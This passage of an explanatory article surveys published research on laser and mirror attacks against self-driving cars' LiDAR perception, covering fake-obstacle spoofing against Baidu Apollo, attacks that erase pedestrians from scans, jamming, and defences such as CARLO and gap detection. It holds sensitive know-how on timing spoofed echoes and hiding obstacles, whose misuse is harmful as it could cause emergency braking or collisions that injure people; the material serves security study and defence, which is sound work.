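where c is the speed of light. Each extra nanosecond of delay therefore adds 15 centimetres. To create a point 5 metres away, an attacker's pulse has to arrive about 33 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires. The LiDAR also stops listening after a set time. Shin and colleagues and the Michigan team both attacked the VLP-16, a rotating 16-beam LiDAR made by Velodyne. It has a range of 100 metres, so it ignores any light that arrives more than 667 nanoseconds after a pulse.

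In *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015), Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues showed that a LiDAR could not distinguish its own echoes from copies. They placed an ibeo LUX 3 one metre from a wall and fired a laser of the same wavelength in response to its pulses. By delaying the responses, they made copies of the wall appear 40, 50 and 70 metres away. The LiDAR's built-in tracker labelled a copy "unknown big" and sometimes "car", but it identified one fake wall as three different objects in less than half a second.

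All these fake walls were further away than the attacker. If an attacker 10 metres from the LiDAR replies instantly, the light takes 33 nanoseconds each way, so the LiDAR calculates a distance of 10 metres. Any delay in the equipment moves the fake point further out. Petit and colleagues could not create anything closer than about 20 metres, which they attributed to a 64-nanosecond delay in their cables and circuits. By the formula above, that delay accounts for only about half the distance.

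Shin and colleagues at KAIST removed this limit. A LiDAR fires its pulses in a regular rhythm, so an attacker who has detected one pulse can predict when later ones will leave. The attacker can then time a fake echo to arrive just after a later pulse leaves, without waiting to detect that pulse. In one test, the spoofing device was 12 metres from the LiDAR and fake points appeared between the two.

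An attack on a moving car depends on this result. A rotating LiDAR accepts light only from roughly the direction it is facing, so fake points appear in the attacker's direction. A device 30 metres up the road and 3 metres to one side is less than 6 degrees off the car's path, so its fake points would be almost straight ahead. Unless the fake points can appear closer than the device, the car has plenty of room to stop.

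The KAIST team could create at most ten points, in a horizontal line 2 degrees wide. They pointed out that at 55 metres this line would be 1.9 metres across, about the width of a vehicle, and argued that a car would have to brake or swerve at once. They had not tested whether driving software would treat ten points as an object.

### From points to an obstacle

In Apollo's documentation, *3D Obstacle Perception* lists the map filter as the first LiDAR stage. This filter does not remove fake points that an attacker places on the road.

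The grid that receives the remaining points reaches out to a default distance of 60 metres. If it does so in every direction, each of its 512 by 512 cells is about 23 centimetres wide. Apollo summarises each cell in eight numbers:

- the greatest height of any point in the cell
- the intensity of that highest point
- the mean height
- the mean intensity
- the number of points
- the direction of the cell from the centre of the grid
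- its distance from the centre
- whether it contains any points

An attacker cannot change a cell's direction or distance, but fake points can change the other six.

For each cell, the neural network estimates objectness (the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle) and positiveness (its confidence in the detection), along with the obstacle's centre, height and type. Apollo builds clusters only from cells whose objectness exceeds 0.5 and drops any cluster whose average positiveness is 0.1 or less, so a fake obstacle has to pass both thresholds.

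### Three blind attempts

Cao and colleagues first improved the KAIST equipment so that it fired faster and focused the beam better. They could then create around 100 points, spread over all 16 of the LiDAR's vertical angles and 8 degrees horizontally. Only about 60 of these, near the centre of the beam, appeared reliably.

The team did this indoors. To find out what would happen on a road, it added the fake points to scans that Baidu had recorded on local roads in Sunnyvale, California, and ran Apollo's perception software on the result. It made three "blind" attempts, which took no account of how the neural network worked:

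1. It replayed fake points recorded by the KAIST team, and then its own larger sets.
2. It moved its own fake points to 100 different directions around the car.
3. It generated 100 random patterns of 160 points each, at distances of 4 to 6 metres.

Apollo did not detect an obstacle in any of them.

The researchers suggested that the fake points were too few and covered too narrow an angle. At 7 metres, 8 degrees covers only about one metre, roughly half the width of a car, and the scan of a real vehicle at that distance contained far more points. The attack is harder against a 64-beam LiDAR, which takes about as long as the 16-beam model to scan its vertical angles, so a laser that fires at the same rate still reaches only 16 of them.

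Their later results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. The random patterns failed even with 160 points, well over the 60 that the laser could reliably produce. Some patterns with only 20 points succeeded once the team had calculated where to put them.

### Turning the laser's limits into mathematics

To choose the points, Cao and colleagues treated the problem as a search for an adversarial example. They called the method Adv-LiDAR and wrote it as

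min L(x ⊕ t′; M)  subject to  t′ = Φ(T′) and T′ ∈ A

T′ is a set of fake points, and Φ converts points into Apollo's grid of numbers. x is the grid for the real scan, t′ is the grid for the fake points, and ⊕ merges the two. M is the neural network, and the loss L is low when M detects an obstacle where the attacker wants one.

The set A contains every pattern of fake points that the spoofing equipment can make, and corresponds to X in Carlini and Wagner's formulation. That formulation penalizes large changes, but Adv-LiDAR does not, because LiDAR pulses are invisible. The attacker is limited instead by how many points the laser can create and where it can put them.

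The team based A, its model of the attacker's capability, on the measurements. It capped the number of fake points at 60 and also tested 20 and 40 to represent weaker equipment. An attacker can move the points nearer or farther by changing the delay, up or down by targeting a different vertical angle of the LiDAR, and sideways within the 8-degree window. Moving the spoofing device around the car lets the attacker place points in other directions.

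In the mathematical version, the attacker starts with a pattern recorded from the real laser and changes it as a whole. If a recorded point is u metres from the LiDAR along the line towards the pattern, v metres to the side and at height h, its new position is

u′ = u·cos θ − v·sin θ + τ

v′ = u·sin θ + v·cos θ

h′ = s·h

Here θ rotates the pattern around the LiDAR, τ moves it along the line and s stretches its height. The search therefore covers only three numbers, compared with four in the attack on stabilised cameras and millions in a pixel perturbation.

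The formula only approximates what the laser can do. It stretches heights smoothly, while the real equipment can put points only at the LiDAR's 16 vertical angles, which are 2 degrees apart, so some calculated patterns may be slightly beyond what the equipment can produce. The formula also leaves out patterns that the laser could make by moving points separately. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they used only part of the laser's capability, so a better search might find stronger attacks.

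Merging the two grids takes more than adding them together. When real and fake points fall in the same cell, the number of points adds up, the greatest height is the larger of the two, and the mean height is a weighted average:

mean = (n₁·h₁ + n₂·h₂)/(n₁ + n₂)

Suppose a cell contains ten real points from the road surface, at height zero, and the attacker adds five points at 1.2 metres. The cell now has 15 points, with a maximum height of 1.2 metres and a mean height of 0.4 metres. The network receives these summary figures, which don't show that ten of the points were on the ground.

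### Searching from many starting points

The loss comes from Apollo's two thresholds:

L = Σ (1 − positiveness × objectness) · W

The sum runs over every cell in the grid. The weight W follows a bell curve centered on the spot where the attacker wants the obstacle. A cell at that spot with an objectness of 0.2 and a positiveness of 0.1 contributes 0.98 times its weight. Raising these values to 0.9 and 0.8 cuts the contribution to 0.28 times its weight. Reducing the loss therefore raises both values that Apollo checks before it accepts an obstacle.

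The search uses gradients, which show which small changes to θ, τ and s would reduce the loss most quickly. Calculating them requires the network's internals, so the attack is white-box. Every step from θ, τ and s to the loss must also be smooth. A pattern that moves by a fraction of a cell would otherwise jump from one cell to the next, so the team calculated each cell's new value as a blend of four neighbouring cells.

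Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, often got stuck when the team applied it directly. The researchers plotted the loss against rotation and distance and found a surface that was bumpy at small scales and nearly flat at larger ones. Adam settled in the nearest dip, often a poor one, when it took small steps, and followed local slopes that pointed the wrong way when it took large ones. Image attacks can get stuck in the same way, but they have many more values to adjust. The laser's limits left Adam with few ways to escape.

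The team calculated the range of rotations and distances that put the pattern in the target area, spread starting points evenly over that range, and ran the Adam optimizer from each one. The broad sampling dealt with the flat loss surface, so Adam only had to make local improvements.

### How often it worked

Cao and colleagues tested the method on 300 scans from Baidu's Sunnyvale recording. An attack succeeded if Apollo detected an obstacle 2 to 8 metres in front of the car.

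Averaged over attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points, the success rate rose from 18.9% with Adam alone to 43.3% with the added starting points. With 60 points, the strongest attack, the improved method succeeded about 75% of the time, which is the figure given in the abstract. If 43.3% is a simple average, the attacks with 20 and 40 points averaged about 27%.

The paper is inconsistent about the size of the improvement. It calls the rise from 18.9% to 43.3% a 2.65-fold increase, but the ratio is about 2.3. The introduction also gives 30% as the success rate for Adam alone. These discrepancies don't affect the main finding, since blind spoofing had produced no obstacles at all.

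Every successful fake obstacle came out of Apollo labelled as a vehicle, even though the loss did not ask for any particular type.

The 300 scans came from a single 30-second recording. At about ten scans a second, they cover roughly the whole recording, and each is nearly the same as the one before. The 75% figure therefore describes one short drive and could be higher or lower on other roads.

An attacker on a real road would not know exactly what the car's LiDAR was about to record, and the laser would not put its points in the same places each time. The team tested these problems separately. To test the first, it added each successful pattern, unchanged, to the next 15 scans, about a second and a half of driving. Apollo still detected the fake obstacle more than 75% of the time on average with 60-point patterns, and generally less often with fewer points.

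For the second test, the researchers recorded five new sets of fake points from the laser and applied the movement they had calculated for the original set. The attack succeeded 87% of the time with 20 points, 82% with 40 and 90% with 60.

Both tests started from patterns that had already worked, so their percentages exclude cases in which the search found none. They do show that a working pattern tolerated modest errors. A roadside attacker could therefore calculate a pattern in advance for a particular stretch of road without needing the car to be in exactly the expected position.

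### How 20 points became 283

Apollo could mistake 60 or fewer fake LiDAR points for a vehicle, although a real vehicle close to the car can produce about a thousand. Cao and colleagues looked at the points inside the boxes that Apollo drew. In one case, Apollo had combined 20 fake points with 263 real reflections from the road and reported a single obstacle of 283 points.

The attack worked because Apollo flattens the LiDAR scan into a grid. A cell with ordinary road points and one high fake point has a high maximum height and many points, much like a cell that contains part of a car. The grid doesn't record how the points are spread between the ground and the top. When the network marks such a cell as part of an obstacle, Apollo puts everything in the cell into the cluster, including the road surface. Most of the cluster's points are therefore real road points, and the attacker only has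 to add a few fake ones in the right places.

The weakness therefore lay as much in the preprocessing as in the neural network. The team proposed removing ground reflections before building the grid, giving the network more information about each cell's height, or avoiding the flattening. It did not test how much these changes would help.

### Braking and freezing

To test whether the car would react to a fake obstacle, Cao and colleagues fed continuous sequences of altered scans that had fooled the detector into Sim-control, a tool included with Apollo that replays recorded sensor data and shows what the planning software decides.

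In the first scenario, the car was moving when the fake obstacle appeared. Apollo braked, cutting the car's speed from 43 km/h to zero within a second. Apollo can overtake slower traffic, but only with a minimum gap that depends on the relative speed. The fake obstacle was too close for that. The researchers warned that such braking could injure passengers or cause the vehicle behind to hit the car.

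Stopping from 43 km/h, or about 12 metres a second, in one second requires an average deceleration of about 1.2 g. An ordinary car generally manages no more than about 1 g on a dry road, and less on a wet one, so it would take longer to stop. The simulated car can stop faster because Sim-control has no vehicle physics and moves the car exactly as the software plans. The simulation is good evidence that Apollo would command an emergency stop, but not of how a real car would then move.

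In the second scenario, the car was waiting at a red light when the fake obstacle appeared. The light turned green and the car did not move. Apollo can steer around a stationary object, but by default it needs at least 15 metres to do so. An attacker could keep the laser on the car and block the junction.

This "freezing" attack is the more plausible of the two. The car is stationary, so the attacker does not have to track a moving LiDAR, and the real part of the scan hardly changes. The absence of vehicle physics also matters less, because the attack keeps the car still.

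Both cases began with sequences in which the attack on the detector had already succeeded, so they show how Apollo responds to a fake obstacle, but not how likely a whole attack is to work.

### What "production" meant for Apollo 3.0

Cao and colleagues chose Apollo partly because of its ties to industry, noting that it had over 100 partners and mass-production agreements with companies including Volvo and Ford. Their project page, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based AV Perception*, describes the target as "Production-Grade AV". The simulations used Apollo 3.0.

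Apollo's release notes also call version 3.0 a "production ready version", but only for driving at low speed in a closed venue, meaning a private site such as a campus or park. 42how's *After 441 days of intensive learning* (2018), a trade report on the launch, mentions the commissioning of 100 Apolong buses, which could drive themselves under set conditions. In the notes for the previous version, 2.5, which covered highway driving within mapped areas, Apollo told users to test it with support from its engineers. From version 6.0 onwards, the notes state that the models are for research only and discourage commercial use.

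Driving at 43 km/h on a public road in Sunnyvale therefore goes beyond what Apollo said version 3.0 was ready for. The researchers attacked code that companies were building on, which makes their result more relevant than an attack on a detector built for the experiment. They didn't show that any car on sale used this detector, and an agreement to mass-produce vehicles isn't evidence of that either.

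The version of the neural network is also somewhat uncertain. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), a later study that developed an attack needing no knowledge of the model, says that Adv-LiDAR targeted the Apollo 2.5 model. The difference probably matters little to the driving tests, since the altered scans also produced obstacles in version 3.0.

### From recorded roads to a moving car

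The researchers used a real laser indoors to produce the original fake points and carried out the rest of the attack in software, including moving the points into their calculated positions. They did not fire a laser at a car, and the paper doesn't report firing a calculated pattern back into a LiDAR.

The fake points also came from a different sensor than the road scans. They were captured with the 16-beam VLP-16, while the road scans came from Velodyne's 64-beam HDL-64E. Cao and colleagues argue that the two sensors are similar enough in design for the same laser attack to work on both, but they did not try it on the HDL-64E. According to Apollo's *Release 6.0* notes, which also cover earlier versions, Apollo 3.0 added support for 16-beam LiDAR. A car with that sensor would match the laser experiments better, though its scans would contain fewer points than the road scans used in the tests.

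The software also simplified the merging of scans by adding the fake points to the real ones without removing any. Shin and colleagues explain that the VLP-16 reports only one point for each direction in two of its three modes. In those modes, a strong false echo could replace the real point behind it. With at most 60 fake points the loss would be small, but it might include road reflections that helped form the obstacle.

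Aiming is a more serious difficulty because the laser has to hit a small sensor on a moving vehicle. The researchers said they could not show that this was feasible without road tests. Shin and colleagues also called aiming one of the main obstacles. They thought an attacker could make it easier by driving at the same speed as the target or by widening the beam, since a LiDAR is much more sensitive than it needs to be to detect light shone straight at it. Cao and colleagues planned to test a LiDAR mounted on a real vehicle outdoors and then run drive-by experiments.

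The white-box assumption is easier to defend for Apollo, whose code is public, than for software that a company keeps secret. An attacker would still need a recording of the road from near the car's position, because the search calculates the fake points for a particular scan.

### Making the echo harder to fake

To create a fake point closer than the spoofing device, an attacker must predict when the LiDAR will fire its next pulse. If the LiDAR fired at slightly irregular times, the prediction would fail. Shin and colleagues considered this the most cost-effective defence because the LiDAR could keep rotating at a constant speed and would lose little performance.

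If the LiDAR also varied the shape of its pulses, an attacker would have to receive each one before copying it, so the fake points could only appear further away than the attacker. This would prevent a fake obstacle five metres ahead unless the attacker was closer than that, but it would not stop the fake walls that Petit and colleagues had created. Shin and colleagues found no LiDAR on the market whose specifications mentioned random pulse shapes. Researchers later tested newer sensors with better protection.

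Narrowing the angle from which a LiDAR accepts light would reduce the number of fake points. The KAIST team calculated that the VLP-16 needed an angle of only 0.0048 degrees to receive its own echoes, but measured an actual angle of about 2 degrees, some 400 times wider. The extra width makes the sensor more sensitive, and some of it allows for manufacturing imperfections, so a maker could not remove it all without shortening the LiDAR's range.

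Cao and colleagues also suggested retraining the neural network on their fake obstacles and comparing LiDAR data with data from cameras and radar. They expected the comparison to make an attack much harder, as long as most of the sensors were working correctly. Retraining is more obviously limited, because the network would learn to reject the patterns this search had found, while an attacker with a different search, or a laser that could create more points, would have different patterns to try.

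## LiDAR attacks that need no knowledge of the model

The 2019 attack on Apollo relied on the neural network's internals, which few companies publish. For *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Jiachen Sun, Yulong Cao and Z. Morley Mao of Michigan and Qi Alfred Chen of Irvine used the 2019 method to calculate 20 patterns of fake points that fooled the newer Apollo 5.0, but none of them fooled either of two other detectors.

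The researchers also wanted to know why a pattern of 60 points had passed for a car a few metres ahead, when a real car at that distance returns about 2,000 points and fills about 15 degrees of the LiDAR's horizontal view. They suspected that detectors of different designs shared a weakness that let such a sparse pattern through. If so, an attacker could exploit it without knowing which detector a vehicle used.

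### Why a few points can pass for a car

Real cars often return few points, either because another vehicle blocks the LiDAR's view of most of the car or because the car is far away. A LiDAR fires its pulses at fixed angles, so they spread apart with distance, and the number that hit a car falls roughly with the square of the distance. A car that returns 2,000 points at 6 metres would return about 80 at 30 metres. Detectors have to recognise such cars, so they learn in training to accept sparse clusters.

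A sparse cluster of points is physically plausible only in some places, because laser light stops at the first solid surface. A nearby car can be partly missing from a scan only if something closer blocks the light, which Sun and colleagues call inter-occlusion. The car's own body also blocks light, so the laser cannot reach inside or pass through it, which they call intra-occlusion. A fake car of 60 points, six metres ahead on an open road, violates both constraints. Nothing in front of it explains the missing points, and hundreds of pulses have apparently passed through solid metal.

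The team tested three detector designs to find out whether they apply these rules. Apollo 5.0, like earlier versions, uses an overhead grid. PointPillars, which is also part of the open-source driving system Autoware, divides the scene into vertical columns, and PointRCNN works on the points directly. The researchers cut the points of 100 partly hidden cars out of KITTI scans and moved them to an open spot 5 to 8 metres in front of the vehicle. All three detectors still recognised every car, and their confidence changed by less than 10% in 99.5% of cases. The result was the same for 100 cars taken from more than 30 metres away, with confidence usually changing by less than 7.5%.

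The researchers attribute the first result to neural networks responding mainly to local patterns. A car may be several metres behind the vehicle that hides it, so the network learns to infer the whole car from the visible part, whether or not anything is hiding the rest. They attribute the second result to detectors being deliberately designed to recognise a car wherever it is, even though the number of points a car returns, unlike its shape, depends on its position.

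### A black-box attack with up to 200 points

The attacker does not need to know the detector's internals or see its outputs on test inputs. They can take the points of a hidden or distant car from a public dataset, or simulate a LiDAR scanning a 3D model of a car, and move the pattern to the chosen spot. The team made 100 patterns of each kind, each with 5 to 200 points. The upper limit was the number of fake points its improved laser equipment could reliably create within a horizontal window of 10 degrees. One pattern of 38 points, less than 5 degrees wide, fooled all three detectors.

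Sun and colleagues added the patterns to about 15,000 KITTI scans. The average success rate was around 80%, and patterns of more than 60 points exceeded 80% on every detector. The paper reports that success levelled off at about 85% for patterns of more than 80 points, but later gives over 95% for the largest patterns when it compares them with the defences.

The attack succeeded more often as PointPillars and PointRCNN improved during training, as one would expect if learning to find hidden cars also means learning to accept sparse clusters of points as cars. Training on fake cars lowered the success rate only a little, from 83.6% to 70.1% for PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% for PointRCNN, and made both much worse at detecting real cars that were hard to see.

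Nearly all of these tests were digital. The equipment could place points only to within about 10 centimetres, and the team produced two finely controlled patterns with a real laser in the laboratory. When it added recordings of those patterns to the KITTI scans, they fooled Apollo in 87.7% of cases, PointPillars in 98.1% and PointRCNN in 74.9%. Imprecise placement therefore seems a smaller obstacle than aiming at a moving vehicle, which the team did not attempt.

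### CARLO: checking whether light passed through the car

The same physical rules offer a way to detect the attack. CARLO, the team's first defence, checks each box that a detector draws around a supposed car. It runs after the detector and needs no retraining. A quick test looks at the wedge of space that the LiDAR sees through the box and computes

g = (points behind the box) / (all points in the wedge)

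Suppose the wedge contains 2,000 points, of which 60 are fake and 1,700 come from the road and buildings behind the box. Then g is 0.85, although a solid car would have blocked most of that light. The test takes about 5 milliseconds per box. Reflections from the road surface can make real and fake cars harder to tell apart when the box is slightly misplaced, so CARLO uses g only to decide the clear cases.

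For the doubtful ones, it divides the box into 25-centimetre cells and traces the path of each laser pulse:

f = (cells that light crossed) / (all cells in the box)

Light cannot cross the inside of a real car, so f stays low. In the team's tests, f values for real and fake cars did not overlap. Calculating f takes roughly 100 milliseconds per car, the time a LiDAR commonly takes to complete a sweep. CARLO calculates it only for doubtful boxes, which brought its average to 8.5 milliseconds per car.

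About 0.5% of the cars that CARLO rejected were real, and all of those were at least 40 metres away. CARLO slightly improved normal detection because it also removed some of the detectors' mistakes, such as a flower bed identified as a vehicle. An attacker who knew about CARLO might try to shrink the detector's box so that it contained less empty space. The team tried this with a modified version of the 2019 search and failed, because moving the pattern barely changed the size of the box.

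### Sequential view fusion: showing the detector what the LiDAR sees

The second defence, sequential view fusion, changes the detector itself. From the LiDAR's position, a hidden car appears right beside whatever hides it, while the points of a fake car appear scattered among reflections from the road. A network that uses this front view may therefore be able to learn the rules of occlusion.

Some detectors combined the front view with a 3D or overhead view. Sun and colleagues rebuilt two of them, MV3D and MVF, and found them as easy to fool as PointPillars because they relied mostly on the other view. Their defense, sequential view fusion, uses a separate network to estimate from the front view the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle, then passes every point and its probability to the main detector. Patterns from the 2019 method scored below 0.08 on average, compared with about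 0.73 for real vehicles, and patterns designed to fool the new network stayed below 0.2.

| | Average attack success | Success with the largest patterns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | about 80% | over 95% | none |
| CARLO | 5.5% | under 9.5% | 8.5 ms per car |
| Sequential view fusion | 2.3% | under 4.5% | retraining and slightly lower accuracy |

Accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points on KITTI's 100-point scale for cars of moderate difficulty. The team tested sequential view fusion only on PointPillars and PointRCNN, because it could not retrain Apollo's model.

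Both defences depend on the attacker being able to spoof only a small number of points. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that about 1,500 well-placed points might match a real car so closely that no detector could distinguish the two. They argued that the vehicle should brake in that case.

### Turning CARLO against real cars

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues rebuilt and retested both defences. Duke University led the study, but Cao and Mao were co-authors, so the check was only partly independent. It confirmed that both defences worked against fake cars 5 to 8 metres away, the range used in the original tests.

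At 30 metres, however, CARLO made almost no difference. A distant box covers a narrower wedge with fewer points in it, so real and fake cars look more alike. An attacker could start a fake car at 40 metres and move it steadily closer. By the time the fake car reached the range where CARLO works, the victim vehicle would already be tracking it as an approaching car and might have started to brake.

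Hallyburton and colleagues also found a way to make CARLO reject real cars. If an attacker places fake points behind a real car, in no particular pattern, g rises as if light had passed through the car. With 200 points, the attack removed real cars 50 metres away in over 40% of attempts.

The same study retested Shadow-Catcher, which examines the shadow behind an object, where the LiDAR records no points, and found that it performed worse than its designers had reported. They had tuned it on their test data and given it each object's true position, whereas a real system would have only a detector's estimate.

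### Making a real obstacle disappear

All these attacks add points to the scan. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) used fake echoes to remove points instead. Its six authors worked at Michigan, the University of Florida and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo.

The method combines two ordinary features of LiDAR systems. One pulse can produce several echoes, for example from a window and the wall behind it, and most LiDARs keep only the strongest by default. They also filter out echoes from very close range, where measurements are unreliable and reflections from the car's own roof are common. An attacker can send a stronger fake echo timed to appear within that range, so the sensor keeps it instead of the real one. The filter then removes the fake echo too, leaving no point in that direction.

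The width of the discarded zone depends on both the sensor and the software. For the VLP-16 LiDAR used in the earlier attacks, it was 40 centimetres in Autoware and 90 centimetres in Apollo. At 90 centimetres, the false echo has to arrive within 6 nanoseconds of the pulse leaving. Setting the software limit to zero would not remove the weakness, because the sensor has its own 40-centimetre filter, which users usually cannot change. Recording two echoes per pulse did not stop the attack either, because the injected light was so strong that the sensor registered nothing else.

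The attacker needs to know the LiDAR model and roughly which driving software the vehicle uses, but nothing about the detector. The spoofed points don't have to form a car, so their exact positions hardly matter.

### How wide a gap the laser can make

With better equipment, the team could control thousands of points instead of 200. Indoors, at 2.5 metres, it reliably emptied a sector 45 degrees wide. The VLP-16 measures 80 points per degree, so this is about 3,600 points. At a distance d, a sector of angle θ hides an area of width

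w = 2d · sin(θ/2)

so 5 degrees covers about 0.9 metres at a distance of 10 metres, enough for a pedestrian. The laser weakened with distance and removed fewer points in daylight than at night. In an outdoor test, a pedestrian walked past a parked car with a LiDAR on its roof, 4 metres away. With the laser 8 metres from the LiDAR, all the pedestrian's points vanished while they crossed the targeted sector.

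Cao and colleagues measured the effect on detectors by deleting sectors of KITTI scans around 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles, at distances of 6 to 28 metres. The table gives the sector width at which each system stopped detecting the object.

| System | Pedestrian | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 2° | 6° |
| Apollo 5.0 | 3° | 15° |
| Autoware | 8° | 23° |

The figures for Autoware are higher partly because the team counted an attack on it as successful only when every point of the object was removed. The other two systems failed to detect objects that still had some points left.

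### Collisions in simulation and a slow real car

The team then ran Apollo 5.0 in the LGSVL driving simulator. A car accelerated towards 32 km/h with a pedestrian or a stationary car ahead at a crossing. Without the attack, Apollo slowed down and stopped. When the simulated attack hid the obstacle, Apollo kept accelerating. The obstacle sometimes reappeared as the car approached, but too late for it to stop. A car travelling at speed v with braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is about 6.6 metres at 32 km/h and 6 metres per second squared, not counting reaction time. Collisions occurred even when the attack hid the obstacle for only 40% of the drive.

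These simulations assumed that every point in the sector disappeared and that the attack worked at a longer range than the team had demonstrated with the real laser. Apollo normally stops more than 10 metres short of an obstacle, so the attack had to start further away, but the team's outdoor tests went no further than 10 metres.

To attack a moving LiDAR, the researchers mounted the laser on a motorised turret that tracked the LiDAR using a camera. They put the LiDAR on a robot vacuum cleaner moving at 0.1 metres per second, and then on a car driven at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone 5 metres away. The success rate for removing at least 90% of the obstacle's points was 95.9% for the robot and 92.7% for the car. For removing every point, it was 85.4% and 83.6%, with failures mostly due to imprecise aiming.

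At 5 km/h, a car covers 5 metres in under four seconds, or about 36 LiDAR sweeps. The test therefore showed tracking at walking pace over a short distance, with a person driving. Cao and colleagues said that higher speeds would require more precise aiming or a stronger laser.

### Why the earlier defences fail, and what a gap reveals

CARLO detects fake cars, so it cannot restore a missing one, and it even made the attack slightly easier. The average gap needed to hide a pedestrian from PointPillars was 3.3 degrees without CARLO and 2.7 degrees with it. For a vehicle, the figures were 8.8 and 8.0 degrees. When only a few real points were left, PointPillars sometimes still detected the object, and CARLO then rejected it as fake.

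Another defence searched the shadows in a scan for hidden objects. It missed every object whose points had all been removed, because it needed some of them to remain. Cao and colleagues extended it to look for shadows that no detected object could have cast. This version caught 91.2% of attacks but raised an alarm in 17.5% of normal scenes.

Their simpler defence worked better. It sorts the points by horizontal direction and looks for gaps wider than 1 degree, because the attack empties a whole sector. It caught all 3,000 simulated attacks and raised false alarms in 0.02% of about 7,480 normal KITTI scenes. It also made no errors on 686 scans from the team's own LiDAR, 611 of them attacked. It took about 8 milliseconds per scan. It cannot detect attacks that add points, and an attacker who fills the gap with stray points might avoid detection.

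### Invented obstacles and missing ones

A fake obstacle can make a vehicle stop unnecessarily, and hiding a real one can make it fail to stop. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) notes that researchers consider hiding real objects more dangerous because it is more likely to cause fatal collisions. The simulations support this view. The fake obstacle in the 2019 study caused hard braking or a blocked junction, which can injure people, but hiding an obstacle caused the car to hit a pedestrian.

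Hiding an obstacle is also harder than faking one. A fake car five metres ahead may trigger emergency braking within a second, but an attacker has to keep a real one hidden until the vehicle can no longer stop. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists the conditions for a removal attack to end in a collision, including close range, an almost uninterrupted attack and software that gives LiDAR priority over other sensors.

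This difference matters for defences such as CARLO, which discard doubtful obstacles. If they discard a real obstacle by mistake, the vehicle misses it, which is the more dangerous error. The vehicle could instead slow down when a check fails, as Sun and colleagues suggested for very dense fakes, but an attacker could then stop it by making the check fail.

### Newer LiDARs, jamming and mirrors

Some newer LiDARs randomise their pulse timing, a defence that Shin and colleagues favoured, and give their pulses distinctive shapes, a technique called pulse fingerprinting. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, these features make it difficult to inject a chosen pattern. The survey also describes a removal attack on newer sensors that does not need to match their timing.

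An attacker who knows nothing about the perception model can fire pulses much faster than the LiDAR does, so that false light arrives whenever the sensor is measuring. This is closer to jamming than to spoofing, because it produces nearly random points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes it as one of the most effective attacks known and notes that existing countermeasures still left systems unable to detect pedestrians. Because the attack replaces real distances with random ones, the point cloud retains little usable information. The study therefore tries to rebuild the scene from the full waveform, the record of received light from which a LiDAR normally extracts only the echoes.

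Attackers can limit the jamming to the moments when the LiDAR faces a chosen sector. According to *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, erasing a whole region is powerful but can overheat the equipment, while changing a few points around an object takes less effort but is less reliable.

Other researchers have attacked LiDAR without lasers. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used ordinary mirrors to add and remove objects in LiDAR data and tested the effect on Autoware. A mirror sends the LiDAR's pulse in another direction, but the sensor calculates positions as if light had traveled in a straight line, so whatever the pulse hits appears to be behind the mirror. The mirror's own surface may return nothing. Random timing and pulse fingerprinting should not stop this attack, because the echo comes from the LiDAR's own pulse. *MirrorGuard* (2026) proposes software that removes these phantom points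 individually and claims to be the first of its kind.

False points can also mislead the software that estimates a vehicle's position by matching successive scans. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) demonstrated such an attack in *D-SLAMSpoof* and proposed checking the estimated position against inertial sensors, which are themselves vulnerable to sound.

Sun and colleagues measured success one scan at a time, but a vehicle follows objects over many scans. *ATLAS* (2026) is a benchmark that uses driving data published by Waymo, a robotaxi company, to test detectors that combine several scans. Some of its fake cars stay at a fixed distance from the vehicle, as if the attacker were driving alongside, and others stay in one place on the road, as if the laser were at the roadside. It also simulates removal attacks of different widths. Because the attacks are simulated, the benchmark can compare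 detectors under identical conditions, but the results depend on how accurately it models what a real laser can do.

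## Whether combining cameras and LiDAR stops the attacks

A laser that adds false points to a LiDAR scan does not change the camera's picture, so a car that compared the two could detect the mismatch with an empty road and discard the fake obstacle. This is the strongest response to attacks on a single sensor, and the team that created the fake obstacles suggested it in 2019. Many self-driving systems already use sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate, because cameras capture colour and texture while LiDAR measures distance.

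Stopping attacks by combining cameras and LiDAR depends on at least one sensor staying accurate and the fusion software giving it enough weight. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue that as long as one sensor escapes the attack, some possible fusion algorithm could use it to correct the result. A particular car may not run such an algorithm.

With only two sensors, the simple rules for settling a disagreement leave attacks that can succeed by fooling just one sensor. If the software reports an obstacle when either sensor detects one, an attacker has to fool both sensors to hide a real obstacle but only one to create a fake. If the software reports only obstacles that both sensors detect, an attacker has to fool both to create a fake but only one to hide a real obstacle.

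### Printed shapes that a LiDAR misses

The stickers on the stop sign changed its colours, which barely affect a LiDAR. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) changed an object's shape instead. The team, from Michigan, Baidu and the University of Illinois, started with a cube whose surface was a mesh of small flat faces. A program moved the corners of these faces, simulated the LiDAR points the new shape would return, and added them to a real road scan. It repeated this until the LiDAR detector in Apollo 2.0 no longer reported an object.

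A 50-centimetre object escaped detection in 32 of 45 combinations of position and orientation, and a 75-centimetre one in 23. With a black-box version of the attack, which made random changes and kept the best, the counts were 28 and 16. The team then printed an object at full size and drove a car with a LiDAR past it. Apollo's detector missed the object in all 36 frames, which cover less than four seconds of driving at about ten sweeps a second. However, it also missed a plain box of the same size in 6 of 18 frames.

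This attack had no designed effect on a camera, so fusion might have stopped it.

### One shape against two sensors

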